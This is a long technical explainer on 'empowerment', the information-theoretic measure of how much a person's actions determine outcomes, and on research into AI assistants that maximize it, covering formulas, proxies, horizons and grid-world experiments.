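# What an Assistant Does When It Maximizes Another Agent's Empowerment

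## What it means to maximize another agent's empowerment

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed it as a general-purpose motive for organisms and robots that have no particular task. They started by observing that living creatures pursue different things, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, but that success in each case brings more options later. Similarly, players of the board game Othello who keep many moves available do better on average.

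In that original use, an agent raises its own empowerment, but an assistant can raise someone else's. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should choose actions that maintain the empowerment of the human it works with. They offered this as a rough, language-free counterpart to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm people. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants using this idea and tested one with real users. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to language models that suggest code. In all of this work, the assistant is the artificial agent, and the person is the human, real or simulated, whose empowerment it tries to raise.

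### Why leave the person's goal out

The more common approach is goal inference, in which the assistant watches a person, guesses their goal, and helps them reach it. Du and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. The assistant's list of candidate goals may not include the real one, and its model of human behaviour may be wrong because people do not act like the approximately rational agents such models assume. In their toy example, a robot operates several doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot concludes that they want door B, so its help is useless.

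*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) points out that people may not know their own goals, or may change them. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) notes that goals can also be ambiguous or even contradictory. The assistant could ask, but Ellis and colleagues note that questions interrupt the person, which is a real problem for someone in the middle of writing a program.

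The positive argument comes from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and survival. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that being able to reach many future states is among the most general of these. They cite a theoretical result by Turner and others that, under certain symmetry conditions and for most distributions over goals, the action leading to the larger set of future states is more likely to be optimal. So an assistant that knows nothing about a person's goal has good odds of helping if it widens the person's choices. This argument is about averages, and Franzmeyer and colleagues say it guarantees nothing for any one person.

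The case for maximizing empowerment also depends on how well the assistant could infer the person's goal instead. Du and colleagues found goal inference preferable when the set of candidate goals was small and correct. Even without inferring a goal, the assistant still needs to know which actions the person can take and what would follow from them. Myers and colleagues list the need for access to the human's actions as a main limitation of their method.

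### Four buttons

Suppose a person has four buttons, and each always lights a different lamp. The person can bring about any of four outcomes, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three distinct outcomes are possible, and empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, empowerment is 0, because the person's choice of button makes no difference.

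Empowerment measures outcomes instead of counting actions, so Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single logical action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introductory chapter, *Empowerment*, that for any deterministic world with distinct outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

The general definition uses three quantities from information theory. Let $A$ be the action (the button) and $S$ the state that follows (the lamp).

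- The entropy $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the lamp before learning anything.
- The conditional entropy $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows which button the person pressed.
- The mutual information $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$ is the difference: how many bits knowing the button tells you about the lamp.

Mutual information depends on how often the person presses each button. Take the panel with three lamps. If the person presses every button a quarter of the time, the shared lamp lights half the time and the other two a quarter each, which gives 1.5 bits. If the person presses each of the two duplicate buttons a sixth of the time, and each of the others a third of the time, all three lamps are equally likely and the figure is 1.58 bits. No other mix does better. Empowerment is this best achievable value:

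$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can get through a communication line despite noise. Here the person is the sender, the world is the line, and the later state is the signal received.

Empowerment is a maximum over hypothetical behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to take actions in the proportions that achieve it. In an example from Salge and Polani, an agent that maximizes its own empowerment may prefer a position from which it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps, because the option adds to its possible outcomes.

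In the original definition, Klyubin and colleagues took $S$ to be the reading of the agent's own sensors, so an effect counts only if the agent can perceive it. In their example, a neurosurgeon sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, you don't know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) accordingly refers to options that are both available and visible to the organism. Most later work on assistants instead uses the state of the world for $S$, so changes that the person never notices can still count.

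### Variety and leftover uncertainty

Nearly everything an empowerment-maximizing assistant does follows from the formula $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$. Here $H(S)$ is the variety of outcomes, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the person has acted. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, interprets the objective as a push for varied observations, provided they stay controllable.

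A panel needs both variety and dependability to score above 0 bits. Lamps that come on at random, whichever button is pressed, have variety but score 0, as does the perfectly dependable panel with all four buttons wired to one lamp. The score is variety minus leftover uncertainty, so a change that adds one bit of each leaves it the same.

An assistant therefore has three ways to raise the person's score over time:

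- It can increase variety, for example by clearing a blocked path or supplying a tool, so that the person's actions lead to more distinct places. Standing back belongs here too, because an assistant that settles the outcome by itself removes the variety that depended on the person.
- It can reduce leftover uncertainty, by getting the world (or its own behaviour) to respond in the same way whenever the person does the same thing.
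- It can sustain both, by keeping choices reversible and by keeping the person out of situations where their actions stop having effects.

None of these requires the assistant to like or understand the person, or to have any concept of help.

### The assistant is part of the channel

An agent measures its own empowerment over a channel that runs from its actions, through the world, to its later sensor readings. When an assistant measures a person's empowerment instead, the channel runs from the person's actions to the person's later situation, and the assistant is part of that channel. Salge and Polani model the robot as part of the external world through which the human's actions take effect, though unlike the rest of that world, the robot can choose what to do.

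For a single step, write $a_H$ for the person's action, $a_R$ for the assistant's, and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's policy, meaning the rule by which it picks actions. If both act at the same time, the person's channel is

$$p(s \mid a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R)\, P(s \mid a_H, a_R)$$

The assistant's policy, $\pi_R$, changes the channel $p(s \mid a_H)$, even though the physics, $P$, is fixed. So there are two nested maximizations. The inner one runs over hypothetical ways for the person to act, and its maximum is the person's empowerment. The outer one runs over the assistant's real actions and picks the ones that make this empowerment large.

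Suppose the assistant controls the fuse box for the earlier panel with four lamps. With the power on, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant cuts the supply to two of the lamps, two buttons produce darkness, which leaves three possible outcomes (one lamp, the other lamp, or no light) and 1.58 bits. If the assistant instead leaves the supply alone but responds to every press by switching everything off, the person has 0 bits, even though the wiring is intact. The person's empowerment therefore depends both on what the assistant has already done to the world and on what it will do while the person is acting.

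A person's empowerment also depends on what other people do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study an assistant, a user, and a bystander whom the assistant affects but does not include in its objective. They compute each human's score under the joint behaviour of all three, but the assistant maximizes only the user's score.

Salge and Polani also distinguish the person's empowerment from two related quantities. One is the robot's own empowerment, which they propose as a drive for self-preservation. The other is human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the *robot's* sensors. A robot that maximizes transfer empowerment stays where the human can influence it and reacts to the human predictably. Even in this early proposal, Salge and Polani wanted a working robot to combine all three quantities.

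### What researchers actually maximize

Exact channel capacity takes a lot of computation. In the maze that researchers first used to illustrate empowerment, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, so there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and almost ten million of ten. A standard iterative method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds the maximum even when outcomes are noisy, but Du and colleagues note that it does not scale to large state spaces or long stretches of time. Partly for this reason, and partly because of objections to the measure itself, papers on assistants use "empowerment" for several different quantities.

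**Channel capacity.** The original quantity, for a person in state $s$ who takes $n$ actions, is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n \mid s)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

where $A^n$ is the whole sequence of actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the state after the last one. In nearly all existing work these sequences are "open-loop": the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out without looking. Feedback along the way can increase empowerment, and Salge and colleagues cite an example where it does, though they expected little difference in most scenarios.

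Channel capacity doesn't account for the person's limitations, because it counts every action sequence, including ones the person would never find or could not carry out. It also excludes goals by design, but Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that it therefore has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain anything.

**Effective empowerment.** Myers and colleagues drop the maximization and compute the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves:

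$$I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a^H_t)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps in the future. The fraction compares two forecasts of that state, one made with knowledge of the person's current action and one made without it. If the forecasts barely differ, the action had little effect on the state. Yang and colleagues use a closely related measure, with a sequence of actions instead of a single action and a fixed number of steps instead of a random one.

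The reason for the change is that an assistant can collect samples of what the person does, but not of what a more capable or more adventurous person would do. Effective empowerment therefore leaves out everything the person could do but doesn't. Someone who always presses the same one of four buttons has an effective empowerment of zero, even if the other three work. Ellis and colleagues use this property when they say that a programmer typing boilerplate has low empowerment, because the next characters are so easy to predict. A drawback is that the score can rise because the person's habits have become less predictable, with no change in what their environment allows them to do.

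**Counting reachable states.** Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the other agent's "choice" in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states that the agent reaches with positive probability in $n$ steps, given how it behaves. It ignores how likely each state is, so a state the agent reaches one time in a thousand counts as much as one it reaches every time. Entropic choice is the entropy $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$ of the distribution over those states, so it takes their probabilities into account. Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action. It looks only one step ahead and assumes that different actions always lead to different states.

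All three measures leave out $H(S \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that entropic choice minus this term equals the mutual information for the person's actual behaviour, so entropic choice and mutual information are equal in a deterministic world but differ in a noisy one. Leaving the term out lets the assistant estimate choice just by watching, without a simulator or access to the person's actions.

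The state of a shared world includes the assistant's own position, so an assistant that naively maximizes the state's entropy is rewarded for wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues fix this by conditioning on the assistant's actions. Mutual information avoids the problem because the wandering adds equally to $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid A)$ and cancels. Yang and colleagues raise the related worry that a state can remain accessible entirely because of other agents or outside forces. A measure of accessibility does not fall in that case, even though the person's own actions no longer contribute to keeping the state accessible.

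**The variance proxy.** For their user study Du and colleagues needed something fast enough to train an assistant with a human in the loop. They simulate many random action sequences from the current state, collect the final states as lists of numbers, and take the variance:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(S_{\text{final}})$$

The assistant's reward becomes $R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\hat{\mathfrak{E}}$, where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the empowerment proxy $\hat{\mathfrak{E}}$. The proxy assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. Otherwise, the assistant could earn reward by moving the person somewhere turbulent. To support the proxy, Du and colleagues compare it with known empowerment values for a pendulum and find that both peak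 at the upright position. They leave a rigorous study for later.

Even without noise, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a person can end up at either end of a corridor, at position 0 or position 10, with equal probability. The variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can instead end up at any of the eight positions from 1 to 8, again with equal probability, the variance is 5.25 and the empowerment is 3 bits. An assistant that maximizes variance as a proxy for empowerment would choose the two distant positions.

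**Goal-attainment power.** Heitzig and Potham keep the idea of not guessing the person's goal, but they define power through goals anyway, by summing over a wide range of *possible* ones. A goal $g$ is a set of states that would satisfy it. The capability $C^g(s)$ is 1 if the person is already in such a state. Otherwise it is

$$C^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (If the world has reached a final state that does not satisfy the goal, $C^g$ is 0.) Unrolled, this is a discounted chance of attaining the goal: with $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in exactly three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The person's power is then

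$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which expresses a preference for reliability, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. Ignoring delay, two sure goals and four goals that each succeed half the time have the same sum, 2, when $\zeta = 1$, so each set gives 1 bit. When $\zeta = 2$, the two sure goals still give 1 bit, but the four uncertain ones sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

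Heitzig and Potham's measure is related to the two-term formula. For a single choice by a fully rational person, where each goal is one particular final state, they prove that the measure is never smaller than the maximum of $I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)H(S \mid A)$, which equals $H(S) - \zeta H(S \mid A)$. In this bound, $\zeta$ sets how much variety each bit of leftover uncertainty cancels, so at $\zeta = 2$ one bit of uncertainty cancels two bits of variety.

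The expectation in $C^g$ uses a model of how the person *would* act if they had goal $g$. This model can include bounded rationality, the person's limited ability to find and carry out the right action. If the person would usually make mistakes, capability is low even when a perfect sequence of actions exists. Once the model includes such errors, the inequality with channel capacity no longer holds. A drawback is that the result depends on this behaviour model and on the list of goals. In the basic version, every goal on the list has the same weight, however unlikely anyone is to want it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a weighted sum, with weights that change as the assistant learns, would be a middle ground between pure empowerment and goal inference.

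The panel shows how much these measures can differ even when the wiring is deterministic. In the left-hand case, there are four lamps, and the person presses a favourite button nine times in ten and splits the remaining presses evenly among the others. In the right-hand case, two buttons share a lamp, and the person presses all four buttons equally often. All values are calculated one step ahead. The last row ignores discounting, treats each lamp as a possible goal, and assumes that the person presses the correct button for the lamp they want.

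| Measure | Four lamps, strong habit | Three lamps, no habit |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.63 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Discrete choice | 4 states | 3 states |
| Entropic choice | 0.63 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Immediate choice | 0.63 bits | 2 bits |
| Variance proxy | depends on how one numbers the lamps | depends on how one numbers the lamps |
| Goal-attainment power | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

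Channel capacity and goal-attainment power are higher for the panel with four lamps. Effective empowerment is lower for that panel because this person hardly uses it. An assistant that could swap one situation for the other would therefore do opposite things under the two kinds of objective, though both are called empowerment. Immediate choice is 2 bits in the right-hand case because it counts the duplicate buttons as if they did different things.

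### How far ahead, and for how long

Every version needs a horizon, the number of steps ahead at which outcomes are measured. Salge and colleagues explain that differences between situations may show up only after several steps. A person in a hallway and a person in a dead end can both take one step forward, so telling them apart requires a longer horizon. With a five-step horizon, unlocking a door ten steps away doesn't raise the person's current score.

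But a longer horizon is not always more informative. In a small, connected, deterministic grid where staying put is allowed, a person with enough steps can reach every cell from every other cell, so all positions have the same empowerment and the assistant has no reason to prefer one over another. Myers and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by drawing the number of steps at random from a geometric distribution, which gives near outcomes more weight than distant ones. With their discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9, the average look-ahead is about ten steps.

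The horizon doesn't determine when the assistant wants the person's empowerment to be high. The simplest choice is the next step. Under the greedy rule that Salge and Polani describe, the assistant works out which state would follow each available action, computes the person's empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest result, or the highest average if several states could follow. The assistant could instead compute empowerment for every state in the world and plan a route to the highest, but Salge and Polani consider that infeasible in general.

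Later work mostly maximizes a discounted sum over the whole interaction. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$J(\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, E^H(S_t)\right]$$

where $E^H(S_t)$ is the person's $H$-step effective empowerment in the state at time $t$. The $H$ controls how far each measurement looks ahead. The $\gamma$ controls how much later measurements count.

The difference shows up whenever helping involves a temporary loss. Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment, and the assistant could repair a lift, which would reduce this to 1 bit for two steps and then raise it to 3 bits permanently. A greedy assistant never starts the repair, because it lowers the person's empowerment at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 20 without the repair and 26.2 with it, so an assistant that maximizes this total repairs the lift. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the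 totals are 4 and 3, so it doesn't. Whether an assistant will inconvenience the person now to give them more options later can therefore depend on a parameter that the designer chose, possibly for reasons unrelated to the person.

Instead of a plain sum, Heitzig and Potham use a formula with one discount factor for the person's goals, another for the assistant's planning, and extra weight on moments when the person's power is low. That weighting makes two steps at 1 bit count against the repair more than they do in the calculation above, and a step at which the person can do almost nothing counts even more.

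## Clearing obstacles and opening routes

Clearing a blocked path is the simplest way for an assistant to increase variety, the $H(S)$ in $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$. Several research groups have tested this in small simulated worlds.

### From a moved block to a higher score

A person stands in the middle cell of a five-by-five grid. They can stay put or try to move one cell up, down, left or right, but heavy blocks fill all four neighbouring cells, so they always finish where they started. There is only one possible outcome, so $H(S) = 0$ and the person has 0 bits of empowerment.

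Now the assistant pushes the upper block one cell to the left. Within two steps, the person can reach four cells: the middle one, the one the block left, and two beyond it. Moves in this grid always work, so $H(S \mid A)$ stays at 0, and the person's empowerment is now log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

If the assistant pushes the lower block aside too, the person can reach seven cells in two steps, or 2.81 bits. The second push adds 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits for the first. Because the measure is a logarithm, freeing a trapped person is worth more than giving an extra exit to someone who already has one. If the horizon is long enough to cross the whole grid, the second push adds nothing, since the person can already reach all 21 free cells through the first gap.

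A new route adds less empowerment if it is unreliable. Suppose a person can either stay in a room or try a door that opens half the time. There are two actions and two outcomes, but the empowerment is only 0.32 bits, because trying the door doesn't determine which side of it the person ends up on. If the door always opened, the empowerment would be 1 bit.

The measure also counts destinations, so the number of openings doesn't matter in itself. In the toy example from Du and colleagues, the robot operates four doors. If all four start closed and each place counts as one outcome, the person has 0 bits. Opening door B gives them 1 bit, and opening C, which leads to a different place, raises that to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A then adds nothing because it is too small for the person, and opening D adds nothing because it leads to the same place as C.

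Giving D a value of zero treats two routes to the same place as interchangeable. If C sometimes jammed, D would increase the person's empowerment by serving as a spare. But if C opens onto stairs and D onto a ramp, and the person can manage both within the horizon, the ramp adds nothing to the score, however much the person would prefer it.

Du and colleagues also describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could move the objects, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Both get the person to the far end, but if the robot carries them and they can't direct it, their movements have no effect on where they go, so their empowerment is 0 for the whole trip. If the robot clears the hallway, the person can walk down it, stop halfway or turn back.

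### A person boxed in by blocks

Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where a simulated person moves greedily toward a goal and cannot move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent open space. It sees the person and the blocks, but not the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. It assumes the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, but does not model which one they would choose.

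The rival assistant used goal inference. It kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each after every move the person made. Du and colleagues tested it with a list of two candidates, a list of every cell in the grid, and a list that left out the true goal. They also included an "oracle" assistant that knew the goal, to show the best possible result.

They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and reported results for starts in a corner, where two blocks can trap the person, and in the centre, where it takes four. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

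| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
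| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

The mean step counts leave out failed trials, so the published averages for goal inference and empowerment in the centre are not comparable. Goal inference with the large list has the lowest average there after the oracle, at 2.27 steps, but it succeeded in only half of its trials. If each failure counted as the full 1,000 steps, which is a harsh penalty, its average would be about 501, against 4.8 for empowerment.

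A fairer comparison is with the small, correct list, because both methods then succeed every time. With that list, goal inference takes fewer steps, 2.57 against 4.8 in the centre and 4.35 against 5.24 in the corner. The gap is probably larger in the centre because there are four blocks to choose from, and an assistant that doesn't know the goal has no reason to start with the block on the goal's side.

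When an assistant that uses goal inference is wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes moves a block on top of the goal. The person walks up to the block and stops in the next cell. The assistant learns about the goal only from the person's movements, so it learns nothing more, and the two of them stay there until time runs out.

Du and colleagues note that switching to the empowerment objective would fix this, because the person is standing next to a block and moving it would give them another cell to step into. For this reason, Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid assistant.

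Whether this fix works depends on the horizon. In the five-by-five grid, a person who has got out might be standing next to a goal with a block on it. With a very long horizon, they can usually reach 21 cells wherever the four blocks are. Moving the block off the goal makes one cell reachable and another unreachable, so the assistant gains nothing. With a one-step horizon, moving the block away from the person immediately adds a cell they can reach. An assistant with a short horizon therefore keeps clearing the space around the person, which tends to clear the goal too because the person walks towards it.

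The variance proxy was less accurate. With it, the person took an average of 8.79 steps to get out of the corner and reach the goal, and one trial in a hundred failed. Du and colleagues explain that the proxy's errors can occasionally make the assistant block the goal, as goal inference does.

These results are good evidence that the objective frees a trapped person, but weaker evidence that it beats goal inference in general. The simulated person communicates only by moving. A real person who found a block on their goal would probably point at it or complain, and a goal-inferring assistant could use that. Du and colleagues also chose starting positions in which the person is trapped, reasoning that assistance matters most there, so the trials don't show how much the assistant gets in the way of someone who was doing fine. Their study with real users involved landing a simulated spacecraft,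 where the assistant mainly helped by stabilizing it.

### Grids with more blocks

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues used the same kind of grid but added harder versions with five, seven and ten blocks to the original two-block benchmark. They compared their method with Du and colleagues' method, goal inference, an approach that reconstructs the person's reward function from behaviour, and an assistant that acts at random. Each result averages 20 training runs.

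With two blocks, the two empowerment methods ended up with similar rewards, but the older one learned faster. On the harder grids, the new method did significantly better, and the older one did worse than the random assistant.

The new method estimates effective empowerment without simulating any futures. It trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, or vectors:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the current state together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
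- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ describes the same state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a possible future state.

Training pushes the vectors for a situation and a future that really followed it into alignment, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. This is called contrastive learning. Once the networks have learned this well, the products of $\phi$ and $\phi'$ with $\psi$ stand in for the two forecasts that effective empowerment compares, with and without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference:

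$$r = \left(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\right)^{\top}\psi(s^+)$$

If blocks surround the person, knowing which way they tried to step doesn't help predict where they will be later, so the two forecasts agree and the difference is about zero (up to a constant that doesn't affect what the assistant learns). Once the assistant moves the block on the left out of the way, a step to the left makes the person more likely to end up in the cells on that side, and the reward goes up. The assistant learns to move blocks without having any representation of a "blocked path".

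Myers and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to poor scaling. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the two methods differ in what they measure as well as how they estimate it. The older method measures where random movements would take the person. The new method measures effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. Its training data therefore contain information about where the person tends to go, even though the assistant never infers a goal. That information could account for some of the improvement.

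A greedy version of the assistant, which takes the most empowering action at each step and ignores later rewards, did far worse than the version with a discount factor of 0.9. This makes sense in a crowded grid, where one block often has to move before another can, and the first push may not open a route.

All of these tests used a simulated person, which Myers and colleagues list as a limitation, and the grid contained nobody else. When two people share a grid, the assistant may push a box out of one person's way and into the other's. Yang and colleagues later built a grid with boxes, walls and a bystander, and the assistant could also freeze the bystander in place.

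### Holding a door open, or blocking a hallway

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their measures of choice in three kinds of environment. In all three, the agent being helped is another program whose success depends on what the assistant does.

The first is a grid with walls. In one version, a door separates the other agent from what it wants, and the door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. Standing there doesn't benefit the assistant, but it lets the other agent reach every cell beyond the door. This help differs slightly from moving a block, because the assistant has to keep providing it.

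In another version, the door is already open and the other agent wants something at the end of a dead-end hallway. The agent can reach it without help if the assistant stays out of the way, but assistants with a short horizon blocked the hallway.

With a horizon of two steps, an agent at the closed end of a narrow hallway can reach three cells, or 1.58 bits. In the middle of an open floor, it can reach 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that looks only two steps ahead scores higher if it keeps the other agent out of the hallway, just as it would if the hallway were a trap. With a longer horizon, the agent at the closed end can walk back out and reach the open floor, so being in the hallway reduces its empowerment less. Blocking the entrance also starts to lower the assistant's score, since it removes cells that the agent could otherwise reach.

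So a short horizon can help in the block grid, where it makes the assistant clear whatever is next to the person, but it can do harm in the hallway, where it makes the assistant steer the other agent away from its goal. No single horizon is right for both, and an assistant that doesn't know the goal can't tell which situation it is in.

In the other two environments, the obstacles depend on other agents rather than walls. In a foraging game, an agent can collect an apple only if a second agent stands at the same apple at the same time, so the assistant can give it that option by joining it there. In a game of tag, the assistant can protect the other agent's freedom of movement by getting in the way of its pursuers.

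Franzmeyer and colleagues report that across these tests, their assistants performed about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. This is a stronger comparison than one with a random assistant, because cooperative training normally relies on knowing the other agent's goal. The tests also cover more kinds of help than moving blocks. However, the agents being helped were still programs, and a helpful assistant could make a large difference in the games chosen.

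### Fetching a key

In the next experiment, removing the obstacle takes several steps, and the early ones don't help by themselves. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, placed a simulated person behind a locked door the person could not open. The person wanted to reach a particular cell on the other side, but the assistant didn't know this. It maximized a version of goal-attainment power in which every open cell was a possible goal.

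In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the assistant picked up the key, unlocked the door, and then moved out of the way so that the person could get through.

Picking up the key does not itself change where the person can go, so an assistant that considered only the next step would have no reason to do it. The assistant in this experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, so a benefit 20 steps away still counts for 82% of its full value, which makes it worth crossing the grid for a key. The same objective that leads the assistant to unlock the door also leads it to move aside, because in a narrow passage an assistant standing in the doorway blocks the person as effectively as the lock did.

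The objective also puts a lot of weight on the first door. If the person is certain to reach each of $X$ possible goals, then with the settings that Heitzig and Potham used, and only one person in the world, the assistant's reward at each step is

$$U = -X^{-1.1}$$

Suppose that unlocking a door increases the number of reachable cells from 4 to 16. The person gains 2 bits, and the reward rises from −0.218 to −0.047. Unlocking a second door, which increases the number from 16 to 64, also gives the person 2 bits, but the reward rises only to −0.010. The first door therefore increases the reward by more than four times as much as the second. An assistant with this objective would give much higher priority to letting someone out of a small room than to opening another wing of a mansion.

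Unlocking a door to a confusing maze adds less to a person's goal-attainment power than unlocking a door to an open hall of the same size, because the measure also accounts for the person's mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence for anything broader. It used one small grid, built so that unlocking the door was the obvious way to help. A different seed changes the randomness in training, so five successes show that the assistant learns this task fairly dependably, but they are little evidence of how it would do in other layouts. Even for this task, five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A method that worked only 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty.

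### When the new route leads nowhere useful

In most of these experiments, the person's goal was beyond the obstacle. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can't count on this. The case for opening routes anyway is that it helps on average, and there are now some proofs of when it does.

Myers and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

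where $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's discounted total of effective empowerment, $J$ is the reward that the person obtains on average over possible goals, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the person favours better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. It also assumes that every state is reachable, given enough time, under some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant.

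*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that raises its own empowerment. It shows that, in a world with a finite number of states, a state with high channel capacity guarantees the agent some ability to adapt to a task it learns about later, if the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. If the tasks are spread unevenly, a highly empowered state may give the agent no benefit.

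An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment could open a route that doesn't help them. Suppose a person is in a hallway, and the assistant has time to unlock one of two doors. One leads to a kitchen and the other to sixteen empty storerooms. If each room counts as one state, unlocking the kitchen raises the person's empowerment to 1 bit, while unlocking the storerooms raises it to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The assistant therefore unlocks the storerooms, which doesn't help if the person is hungry.

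Besides the problem of uneven goals, Ji and colleagues show that, in worlds with continuous states, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still provide arbitrarily little benefit, because outcomes can be distinguishable without differing in any way that matters. Someone who can put a cup down in any of a million distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of each other, has about 20 bits of empowerment, but for almost any purpose these positions are the same. An assistant could raise the person's empowerment further by making the placement more precise.

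A person may want a route closed even if it leads somewhere important. They may have locked a drinks cabinet to keep themselves out of it, or may want a bedroom wall for privacy. The objective has no term for whether a barrier is welcome. A fallen tree across a path and a garden wall both reduce the number of places a person can get to, and if the assistant's model contains nothing else about them, it has the same reason to remove both. An assistant with a good enough model of the world would leave some barriers in place. A front door lock keeps out burglars, who would take things the owner could have used later, so an assistant that predicts burglary can find that the lock raises the owner's empowerment over time. But this protects only the barriers that preserve the person's other options. It doesn't help when the person simply prefers to have fewer options. In an example from Myers and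 colleagues, a family that decides to have a child has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant to treat the child as an obstacle.

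## Adding options and keeping choices reversible

An assistant can give a person more choices without moving anything, by offering more films, more routes home or more ways to finish a sentence. If each of $k$ items on a menu leads to a different outcome, the person has log₂ k bits of channel capacity. A menu of 1,000 such items gives 6.64 bits more than a menu of 10. Each additional distinct outcome raises the capacity, so no menu length maximizes it.

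### How long a menu should be

Goal-attainment power, unlike channel capacity, allows for a person's mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham show that it peaks at a menu of moderate length.

They assume a "Boltzmann-rational" person, who favours the option that serves their goal but sometimes picks another. Suppose this person wants exactly one of the $k$ items. The model gives that item a weight of $e^b$ and every other item a weight of 1, and the person picks each item with a probability proportional to its weight. Their chance of getting what they want is therefore

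$$p = \frac{e^b}{e^b + k - 1}$$

The number $b$ measures how well the person chooses. At $b = 0$ they choose at random. At $b = 2$ they are about 7 times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one, and at $b = 3$ about 20 times.

The assistant doesn't know which item the person wants, so it adds up all $k$ possibilities. Each has the same capability $p$, so the person's power is

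$$\log_2\left(k\,p^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^b - \zeta \log_2\left(e^b + k - 1\right)$$

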